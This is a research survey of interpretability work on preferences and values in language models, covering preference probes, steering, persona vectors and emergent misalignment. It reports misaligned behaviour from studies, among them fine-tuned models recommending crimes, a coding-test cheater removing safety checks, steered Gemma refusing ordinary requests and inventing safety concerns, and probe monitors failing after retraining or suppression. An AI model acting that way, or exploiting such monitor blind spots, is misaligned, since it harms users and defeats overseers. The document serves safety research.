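Even a simple probe can mislead if the data are badly split. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a probe could tell which of two replies a person had preferred. The probe predicts human preferences rather than the model's own, but the method is close to the one used for utilities. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, and the data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments on pairs of replies. The paper's first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe, but the third version reports 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

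Most of the fall comes from Kirin's mistake of splitting the data by row instead of by pair. Each pair of replies had produced two rows, the difference between the replies' activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. The test set therefore held mirror images of training rows, and a linear probe that gets a row right automatically gets its mirror image right. A second probe, which judged each reply alone, scored 21.75%, far below chance. Its test replies often had a partner in the training data from the same conversation but with the opposite label. The first version had presented this low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. With the data split by pair, the second probe scored 54.9%.

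The correction in version 2 went too far. It gave 56.5% for the first probe, partly because the software cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made the two inputs identical in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and the scoring rule counted all of them as errors.

A larger, nonlinear probe was also sensitive to the order of the replies. It had scored 95.2% in version 1, which always showed the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test, the probe scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%.

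Kirin also withdrew the claim about comparisons, for a reason that applies to every linear utility probe. If a and b are the activations for two replies, then

w·(a − b) = w·a − w·b

A linear probe on the difference between two replies' activations is equivalent to scoring each reply separately, so it can't detect a preference that exists only in the comparison, as in rock-paper-scissors. To look for such a preference, Kirin trained two small neural networks, one that scored each reply separately and one that saw both together. The second did better by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which counts as unresolved under the rule fixed in advance.

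### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues took more precautions. They drew 6,000 tasks from five collections: real requests to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set values against each other. The model can do these tasks, whereas the outcomes in the earlier study were hypothetical. The prompt offers two tasks and tells the model to choose one and complete it. According to the forum report, utilities fitted to independent repeats of the procedure correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so the labels are fairly reliable.

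The team computed activations from prompts that contain one task and no choice. In Gemma they used the marker that closes the user's message, and in Qwen-3.5-122B the last token before the reply. To fit the weights they minimized

Σ (u − w·x − b)² + α · |w|²

where u is a task's fitted utility, x its activations, and |w|² the sum of the squared weights. The second term penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from memorizing, and α sets how heavily. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the weights, 1,000 to choose α and 1,000 to test.

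On tasks outside the training set, the correlation between the probe's scores and the fitted utilities was 0.83 to 0.87 for Gemma, depending on the layer and test set, and about 0.95 for Qwen. A correlation of 0.87 means that the probe accounts for about three quarters of the variation in utilities. The result doesn't depend on any one collection of tasks. When the team dropped each collection in turn and refitted everything, the new direction stayed fairly close to the old one, with cosine similarities between 0.705 and 0.959 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

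The estimate of how much of this is content depends on the strength of the baseline. On topics the probe had never seen, the forum report found a correlation of 0.82 for Gemma's activations and 0.35 for a text encoder. A commenter objected that the encoder had only 22 million parameters and suggested one with 8 billion. The larger encoder did almost as well as a probe on the base version of Gemma, the model before its training as an assistant, which had reached 0.63. So a good part of the apparent gap came from a weak baseline. The paper uses the larger encoder, and the probe on the model's own activations still does better on both models, by a wider margin on unseen topics. Gilg and colleagues note that the encoder's probe also trains on utilities, so it may pick up some evaluation of its own, which would make it a harder baseline to beat.

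The base model's score of 0.63 is hard to interpret as evidence of preferences, because base models only continue text and few people would say that they prefer some tasks to others. The forum report offers two explanations. Base models may already represent what the character they are writing would value, or they may have rich descriptive features that happen to correlate with value. The prediction scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

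### When the preferences change

The evaluation test changes the model's preferences but not the task, which makes it harder for a probe to pass by reading content alone. In the forum report, when instructions made Gemma love or hate a subject, the change in the probe's score for tasks on that subject correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose them. The team then refitted the utilities under each instruction. The new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones, but the original probe, applied to the new activations, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.86 for the model's default preferences.

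Harder tests put a task's topic in conflict with its type. In some, the instruction says "you hate cheese" and the task is a math problem about cheese, which the model would normally like. Other prompts state both sides of the conflict, with a love of cheese and a dislike of math, or the reverse. Gilg and colleagues found that changes in the probe's score still tracked changes in the model's choices, at 0.86 for the one-sided prompts and 0.88 for the opposed ones. In the most fine-grained test, the prompt is a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changes, from fascination with a subject to boredom with it. Out of 50 tasks, the one about that subject showed the largest shift in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

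The prompts "you hate cheese" and "you adore cheese" move the probe's scores in opposite directions. Both make cheese equally prominent, so prominence alone can't explain the scores.

One experiment used a prompt describing a character called Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in suffering. The team paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites and read the probe at the end of a reply written for the model in advance. The gap between the two groups (harmful minus harmless) was −4.52 for the default assistant and +1.15 under the Kross prompt, so only the Kross prompt made the harmful requests score higher. The text encoder's scores didn't reverse.

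The reversal happened only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the Kross prompt shrank the gap without reversing it. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did, but it couldn't reverse that separation when the character changed. Similar reversals appeared on other subjects. When the prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the gap between true and false statements went from +1.9 standard deviations to −1.84, and on political statements Qwen's scores switched sides with the party named in the prompt.

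### Transfer across seven personas

If the model represented each persona's preferences separately, a probe trained on one persona would not work on the others. To test this, Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities under 15 persona prompts and without one, grouped the results by similarity, and kept the default assistant and six distinct personas: an AI convinced it has an inner life, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Kross. They trained a probe on each of the seven and applied it to the activations of the other six, giving 42 combinations.

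The baseline is how well one persona's utilities predict the other's without a probe. All 42 probes beat it, with an average correlation of about 0.44. In some cases, though, the baseline is easy to beat. Kross's preferences are negatively correlated with the assistant's, so the baseline there is negative, and a probe that predicted nothing would also beat it.

When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, with the assistant excluded, its predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the training persona (0.67) than with those of the persona it was reading (0.43). Training on more personas improved the predictions. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

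The seven probes' weight vectors are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09, but this is weaker evidence for separate representations than it seems. If two activations always had the same value, a probe that used only the first and a probe that used only the second would give identical scores despite having perpendicular weights. Activations in a large model often overlap in this way, so it is better to compare the probes' predictions, which do partly transfer.

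Gilg and colleagues have become more cautious in summarizing their work. In the abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference, they call the representation "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they write that "some preference information transfers".

### Steering Gemma's choices

The causal evidence is strongest in Gemma. The team steered the two tasks in opposite directions, as described earlier, and measured strength as a fraction of the typical size of the activations at that layer. As the strength rose from −6% to +6%, the share of trials in which Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Steering only one task moved the share by about half as much. The assistant's vector also worked under all seven personas, and could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

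The team chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task from the earlier tuning runs. Neither matters much, because a strength of 5% already moved the share by 0.94 on the tuning runs.

The forum report had found a much weaker effect, with the same kind of steering shifting choices by about 17 percentage points at its peak. The most likely reason for the difference is the layer. The earlier work took its direction from layer 31 of 62, where the probe predicted utilities best. For the paper, the team tried 20 layers and found that the effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. The best layer for reading preferences therefore comes after the best layer for changing them. The choice of pairs may also have contributed. The earlier test used 300 pairs on which Gemma seemed undecided, but on some of them it always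 chose whichever task came first, and steering had to overcome that habit before it could show any effect.

A patching experiment suggests that Gemma evaluates the tasks while it processes them, stores a choice at the end of the user's message, and reads that choice out over the next few layers. The team ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the marker closing the user's message, and pasted them into a run with the order reversed. Pasting at all layers flipped the model's choice in 57% of cases. When the team pasted one layer at a time, the choice rarely flipped up to layer 24, flipped more than half the time between layers 28 and 34, and almost never flipped at layer 35.

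Gemma's stored choice includes both a position and an evaluation, much as the inconsistent answers in the previous sections would suggest. On a smaller set, pasting flipped 84% of choices. It still flipped 31% when the team replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, so part of the signal encodes only "the task in this position". The rest depends on which task the model preferred.

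### Where the results fail

On Qwen, the probe predicts better than on Gemma and steers hardly at all.

| Test by Gilg and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, at the layer used for steering | 0.874 | 0.946 |
| Biography sentence shifts its task most, out of 50 | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Harm gap reverses under the Kross prompt | Yes, at the end of the reply | No |
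| Shift in choice from steering at 5% | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The team tried six layers, and at layer 38 it raised the strength to as much as twice the size of the activations. The shift stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and didn't grow with strength. The test covered only ten pairs of tasks, which is too few to rule out a small effect but enough to rule out one as large as Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the effect is weak because Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's components. Other researchers have found that adding a single direction works less well in such models. This may explain the result, but so far the preference vector has been shown to affect choices only in Gemma. In Qwen, the probe accurately reads something that may play no part in the choice.

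The second failure matters more for safety. All seven personas came from prompts, while a misaligned goal would come from training, so the team trained Qwen on 1,485 examples to behave as a sadist. The retrained model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs, though its scores on knowledge and arithmetic tests barely fell. A probe trained on the sadist's own activations had a correlation of 0.71. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 when applied to the sadist, and the sadist's probe had one of 0.05 when applied to the assistant. Monitoring this model with a probe trained before its character changed would therefore have revealed almost nothing about its new preferences.

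The experiment can't separate two possible causes of that result, because the prompted transfer results used for comparison came from Gemma. Retraining may build new preferences in a new place, whereas prompting reuses the old one, or large models like Qwen may represent characters separately whether they come from prompting or retraining. Some evidence suggests that the kind of retraining matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model did better than the baseline on all eleven versions that other researchers had retrained to have traits such as sarcasm or remorse, and it gained the most on a version trained to hide malice in helpful advice. Those gains are somewhat overstated because they were measured at the best layer for each version.

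Directions other than the preference vector also predict preferences. The team removed the vector from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the procedure. On tasks from familiar topics, each new probe did almost as well as the first. On unseen topics, accuracy fell sharply after the first removal, so the later directions mostly encoded facts about particular topics. The original vector therefore generalized better across topics. Across personas, however, the second direction predicted preferences about as well as the first, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58.

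The deletion experiment poses the biggest challenge to the strong claim. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token while Gemma made its choices, and 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, even at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of them. They think the choice is probably spread over many directions, and add that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to have an effect. Under either explanation, adding the vector can determine a choice, but deletion gives no sign that Gemma's ordinary choices depend on it.

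### Preference, approval or compliance

Even if the direction does play a part, it could encode something other than preference, most obviously willingness to follow instructions. Steering Gemma upward on every token raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering it downward made it refuse ordinary requests, which are the same effects a compliance direction would have.

Gilg and colleagues have a good answer to the simplest version of this objection, that the vector makes the model obey its persona prompt. If it did, steering under the Kross prompt would push the model toward harmful tasks whichever task received the vector. Instead, the choice follows the steered task, harmless or not. Steering also works when the persona prompt is in an earlier turn, and the probe was trained without persona prompts. Strong steering in either direction produced refusals rather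 than obedience. Steered downward, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify it, and steered upward, it turned away work it considered beneath it.

A commenter on the forum report proposed another explanation, that the direction marks whatever the model is about to write about. The author replied that the probe reads prompts containing only one task, so there is nothing to choose between. This supports the probe's readings, but steering with the vector could still work by drawing attention to one task. In the same report, however, steering moved Gemma's ratings of single tasks from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", which extra attention alone wouldn't explain. The ratings moved only when the researchers steered at the start of the reply or during it. Steering the task's own tokens had no noticeable effect.

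It is harder to rule out that the vector represents general approval. The vector came from choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. A similar single axis, the Valence-Assent Axis, controls judgments of value, sentiment and truth in a smaller Qwen model. The team also gave Gemma a long business request that hid an ethical problem, in which an executive asks for help with an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering upward on just the words that described the problem stopped Gemma from raising it. Steering downward on the matching words of a harmless version made Gemma report nonexistent ethical problems in 49% of cases, compared with 2% when the team steered a neutral passage elsewhere in the request. Gemma's task stayed the same throughout, but its judgment of the conduct described changed.

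On that evidence, the vector seems to represent whether something is good or bad in general more than which tasks the model wants to do. The two agree for most tasks, which is why the probe could be trained on the model's choices. They differ for a task the model approves of but would rather not do, such as tedious work for a good cause. If the vector followed approval there and the model chose otherwise, the probe would give the wrong preference in the cases where a tester most needs it to be accurate.

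## Persona vectors and other value directions

Gilg and colleagues built the preference vector from a model's choices. Other researchers build directions from answers that display a trait, from statements the model supports or opposes, or from stories about an emotion. These directions don't depend on a record of choices, so they might capture a disposition that seldom shows in the model's behavior. The most promising case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer sometimes misbehaves on unrelated questions.

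### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as nervousness or carelessness. The best-known version of the method comes from *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. For each trait, the researchers write one instruction that tells the model to show it and another that tells it not to. They collect the model's answers to a set of questions under each instruction and average the activations over the tokens of each answer. Then they average over each set of answers and subtract:

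v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

In the two-number case, if the answers with the trait average (4, 1) and the others average (1, 1), then v = (3, 0). To measure the trait in a new answer, a researcher computes a weighted sum of its activations, called the projection, using v as the weights. An answer with average activations of (3, 7) scores 9, and one with (1, 7) scores 3. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both sets.

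A persona vector isn't trained to predict labels, so it can't memorize examples the way a large probe can. But it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. If the careless answers are also shorter, the vector partly measures length.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) checks a projection against two other measures. One is a rating of each answer for the trait, from 0 to 100, given by another model. The other is what the tested model decides, such as how many dollars it shares in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The decision matters because a model could sound generous and share nothing.

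Projections follow the trait specified in the prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) varied the strength of each trait in system prompts over five levels, and the projections rose roughly linearly. The relationship was weak only for hallucination.

Projections are worse at predicting which answers will show the trait when the prompt stays the same. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Chen and colleagues' correlations between projections and behavior come mostly from differences between types of prompt, and shrink when the analysis controls for prompt type. In a made-up example, two answers to a "be kind" prompt have projections of 1 and 2 and trait ratings of 12 and 10, while two answers to a "be cruel" prompt have projections of 9 and 10 and ratings of 90 and 88. Projection and rating correlate at 0.99 across all four answers, but within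 each prompt the answer with the higher projection shows less of the trait.

Chen and colleagues also found that trait directions predict how fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes a model's behavior. But unwanted traits tended to shift together, so a rise along one direction doesn't identify which trait the model has acquired. Traits can also overlap in the activations. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervous and careless had a correlation of 0.60, and steering toward nervousness raised carelessness 18% as much as it raised nervousness.

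Training can also change which directions represent a trait. When Chen and colleagues tried to stop a model from acquiring a trait by penalizing any change along its persona vector during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions. A monitor that uses a fixed direction is therefore least reliable after training that suppresses that direction. Adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterward worked better, because the added vector already pushes the model toward the trait and the weights change less to produce it.

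### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects including health, law and personal finance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Using reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers also produced the effect.

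Most answers from these models are still acceptable. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. The three versions gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time on 168 prompts, and 39%, 51% and 42% of the time on another nine. The effect isn't universal. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the insecure code, it misbehaved in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, slightly less often than versions trained on the educational framing.

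Judged only by what they say, these models look incoherent, as did the GPT-4.1 retrained on insecure code that gave conflicting accounts of itself.

### A shared direction behind scattered behavior

The models' internal representations are more orderly. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied several versions of one model, each fine-tuned on different bad advice. For each version, they subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Nadaf reports that the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

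They then ablated the direction, which means removing it from the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1. If u = (1, 0), removing the direction changes activations of (3, 7) to (0, 7). Removing one direction at every layer cut misaligned answers in one fine-tuned model from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at a single layer cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

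The causal evidence is therefore stronger here than for the preference vector, whose deletion left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on its pretraining text. The team looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 candidates and steered with each. Adding one of the ten features they kept could make the original model misbehave, and subtracting one made fine-tuned models behave better.

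The strongest of the ten features, which the team called "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a persona. Its activation alone separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire and have different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. So misalignment in these models is a mix of several characters, and the mix varies with the training data.

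### Misalignment that the tests missed

Wang and colleagues also have the best evidence that activations can reveal a change before behavior does. They trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment began when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

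A model that scores 0% on a misbehavior test may still misbehave occasionally. If it misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, it has more than a one-in-three chance of giving no bad answers in 1,000 tries. The feature may therefore be detecting a disposition too weak for the test to detect, and a much longer test might have found it too.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of test questions also affects whether misalignment shows up in behavior. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a version that didn't cheat. On other tests, the cheating model more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. The feature's activity was therefore a sign of misalignment that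 the other tests detected and the main test did not.

The team acknowledges that this was an easy setting. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, a grader could detect it, and they could compare each model with a slightly earlier version of itself. They picked the feature because it responded in models they knew to be misaligned, so its success is weak evidence that it would detect kinds of misalignment nobody has seen.

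### Where the direction comes from

Soligo and colleagues needed a misaligned model to find their direction. Nadaf asked whether the structure was there before the model became misaligned. Nadaf generated an answer once and had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B read it twice, first after a prompt presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless, then after one presenting the speaker as careful. The answer is identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects only how the prompt describes the speaker.

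Nadaf kept four persona directions from each of four domains, including code and medicine. The sets overlapped at 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 expected for unrelated sets of that size. Directions from formal and casual writing overlapped even more, at 0.80. But the part of the persona directions common to all domains overlapped with the common part of the style directions at only 0.18, which suggests that style doesn't fully explain the persona overlap. The shared persona part also overlapped with the Assistant Axis, a direction for the model's default helpful character, but removing that overlap didn't change the main results.

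Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45% of its answers misaligned, while random directions of the same size had no effect. Removing them throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment entirely. Haseeb and Tahir searched for the parts of the network involved and found five attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention component) in each of their three models. They replaced the output of those heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

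| Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After | After a matched random intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: remove the persona directions during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: replace five heads, medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: replace five heads, financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: replace five heads, sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

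Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance that even one of the 368 candidates would be in all three top fives would be below one in a thousand. But the models' common starting point would make the rankings more alike, and so would computing all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

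Nadaf's ablations also have limits. Removing the persona directions during fine-tuning eliminated the narrow bad advice too, so the ablation may have destroyed the model's ability to play any bad character. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers, far less than Soligo and colleagues achieved with a direction taken from a misaligned model. One explanation is that fine-tuning builds on structure already in the model but also adds new ways of producing misaligned answers. Nadaf couldn't rule out that removing the directions after fine-tuning is a weaker intervention.

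### A character or a goal

On this evidence, a consistent internal cause can produce behavior that looks sporadic. The cause most likely represents a type of character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found single features in four open-weight models that could induce misalignment in up to 62% of answers or return misaligned models to near-normal rates of misalignment. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination. The original models had presumably learned how villains talk from such text.

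A little further training can also switch off the misaligned character. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice for 35 steps, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%. The broad character faded faster than the narrow habit of writing insecure code, which remained more common in a model realigned this way than in one realigned on secure code.

Some researchers propose explanations that don't involve a persona. Nadaf describes one in which fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more readily and perceive more hostile intent in them. In another, training that strengthens one feature also strengthens nearby features. The ablation results fit the persona account best, but they don't rule out this spillover, which would also move many behaviors along a common direction.

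All the rates above come from scoring separate answers, so they don't show whether the villain keeps any aim from one conversation to the next, as a system pursuing its own goal would have to.

### An axis for both good and true

While research on emergent misalignment concerns a model's character, other work looks directly for the model's evaluations. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose statements on contested topics, such as whether abortion should be legal. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and the activations' positions along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions. The team had balanced the statements between those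 the model supported and those it opposed, which made it likely that the direction of greatest variation would represent support.

More surprisingly, steering along the direction also changed whether the model judged news headlines positive or negative. It changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Readings along it correlated at 0.96 with those along an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with those along an axis for true and false statements about alphabetical order. The team called it the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to cover both what is good and what the model agrees is true.

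The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. True and false statements form two groups, and any two axes that separate the groups cleanly will give highly correlated readings, even if the axes point in quite different directions. The steering results are stronger evidence, and Lu and colleagues found them in all eight models they tested.

They also found that steering along the axis can distort a model's reasoning. When they steered the model toward accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it argued that "i" comes before "h". This kind of logical reasoning from a false premise became more common in all eight models as they steered harder against the truth.

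An axis that registers support on every topic is a consistent code for agreement, but the views the model agrees with can still conflict. If a model supported both "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall", the axis would correctly read high for both. In the smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers better than the truth, which also suggests that it encodes agreement.

### Emotion concepts

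Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) reports that they derived each direction from stories Claude wrote about a character feeling the emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that related emotions have similar directions, and that steering along them changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves.

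The emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, not a lasting mood. If they also influence preferences in ordinary use, a passing feature of a conversation could change what the model prefers. This would explain some of the inconsistency that behavioral tests find, and the cause would be visible in the model's internal representations.

It is less certain that the directions encode emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* argues that they may instead encode situations that tend to go with emotions, since stories about fear usually contain a threat. Both interpretations predict most of the reported results, including the effects of steering.

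*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much the decoding evidence proves. It repeated the story method with twelve emotions but replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaged over a story, these vectors scored between 0.84 and 0.88 at separating one emotion from the rest, where guessing scores 0.5. The test stories covered new topics and never named the emotion. So a probe's success in detecting an emotion could come from vocabulary alone. This doesn't weaken the steering results, because word vectors produce no behavior to steer.

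### Values in the abstract and in practice

A direction for a value is more convincing if it works for both the abstract idea and concrete cases of it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models. They trained linear probes on abstract discussions of each value, in which GPT-4o had scored every word for relevance. The probes then identified the right value in written reasoning about decisions and in stories that didn't name it, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic.

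Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model judged that an event involved the value, and which of two actions it chose. It didn't change whether the model judged an abstract passage relevant to the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that resist steering.

They also mention a simpler explanation, which is probably right. The models were almost certain about every abstract passage, and steering barely changes a near-certain answer. A push that raises a 50% probability to 73% raises a 99% probability only to 99.6%. The team had removed near-certain cases from the concrete test but not from the abstract one. The difference may be due more to which examples they kept than to how models store values.

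### The Value Axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" as reinforcement learning does, for how likely the current course is to succeed, so the direction's name is misleading in this context. They wrote conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. To get the axis, they took the first answer after the model had discovered the rule and subtracted the activations before the answer satisfied the rule from those after.

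In Qwen3-8B, readings along this axis fell just before the model abandoned an approach to a math problem, and were higher for correct code than for corrupted code. The model backtracked less when steered toward high value and more when steered toward low value.

Another of their experiments separates this from preference. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word from a short list. The axis reading was highest on that word in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36% afterward. The rise appeared only when the word was in the model's own answer. Raising the reading of a word in the user's list didn't make the model pick it more often. By contrast, steering a task in the prompt with the preference vector decided Gemma's choices. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word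 is.

The two can still affect each other. When the researchers told the trained models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when steered toward high value.

### Representing a value and holding it

A model can represent a value accurately without holding it, just as a novelist can understand greed well enough to write a convincing miser without being greedy. A language model has to predict text by all kinds of people, so it would need representations of honesty, cruelty and loyalty whatever its own dispositions were.

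Models can represent moral concerns without any training as assistants. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on base models for six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The experiment did not show the models acting on these representations. When a dilemma set two concerns against each other, the directions appeared to represent the conflict but not which concern should prevail.

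Steering alone doesn't show that a model holds a value. If a researcher adds a direction for courage and the model picks the braver option, the addition may have worked like a hint about courage in the prompt. A person who has just read a story about courage might also choose differently without having become braver. Evidence that a model holds a value has to come from what it does without the added direction. The model must apply the representation to its own options, its choices must change when a researcher removes the representation, and both must remain true when acting on the value has drawbacks. The misalignment direction meets the second condition in some models.

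### How the method shapes the result

The structure researchers find also depends on how they extract the directions. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to extract directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four values in climate policy debates, such as social justice and duties to future generations. Contrast directions, computed much like persona vectors, come from the difference between answering with a value in mind and answering neutrally. Probe directions come from classifiers that detect whether a question involves the value.

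Contrast directions for the four values had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another, as did two other kinds of direction built from differences between prompts. For probe directions, the similarities were below 0.20. The four values therefore look strongly related when the directions come from prompt differences and nearly independent when they come from probes. The probe direction and the contrast direction for the same value were almost perpendicular, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09.

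A shared component could explain much of this. Suppose each contrast direction is the sum of a part of length 2 that all of them share, perhaps representing arguing for any position, and a part of length 1 specific to one value. If all these parts are perpendicular to one another, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The shared part would do little to help a probe distinguish one value from the others, so the probe could give it no weight.

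Because the directions overlap, adding one also moves the model along the others. Pan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the others in proportion. With two directions at a cosine of 0.8, moving one step along the first and none along the second takes 2.78 times the first minus 2.22 times the second. On a smaller Llama model, they measured the gap between how often a judge saw more of the target value in a steered answer and how often it saw more of the other values. The correction widened this gap from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points.

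Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it, but their results are less clear-cut. Steering with the probe directions produced a gap of 5.8 points, practically the same as steering with the uncorrected contrast directions. The BACH-V probes also steered decisions in six models.

Angles between directions are therefore weak evidence about how a model organizes its values. The same caution applies to the cosines above 0.8 between misaligned models' directions, because those directions are also differences between averages and may share a component unrelated to misalignment. In that case, the better evidence is that removing one model's direction from the other models also removed most of their misbehavior.

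## How these directions change with the role a model plays

Most uses of a truth direction or a persona vector assume that it means the same thing in other contexts as it did where researchers found it. The "opposite day" exchange showed that a few lines of conversation can make that assumption false, and role-play reversed even the direction refitted to withstand "opposite day". Lampinen and colleagues ran further comparisons to find out what causes the reversal.

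### The test

The team had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This makes "yes" correct about as often as "no", so a probe can't do well by learning which answer is usually correct. Some of the questions are generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Others are about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience).

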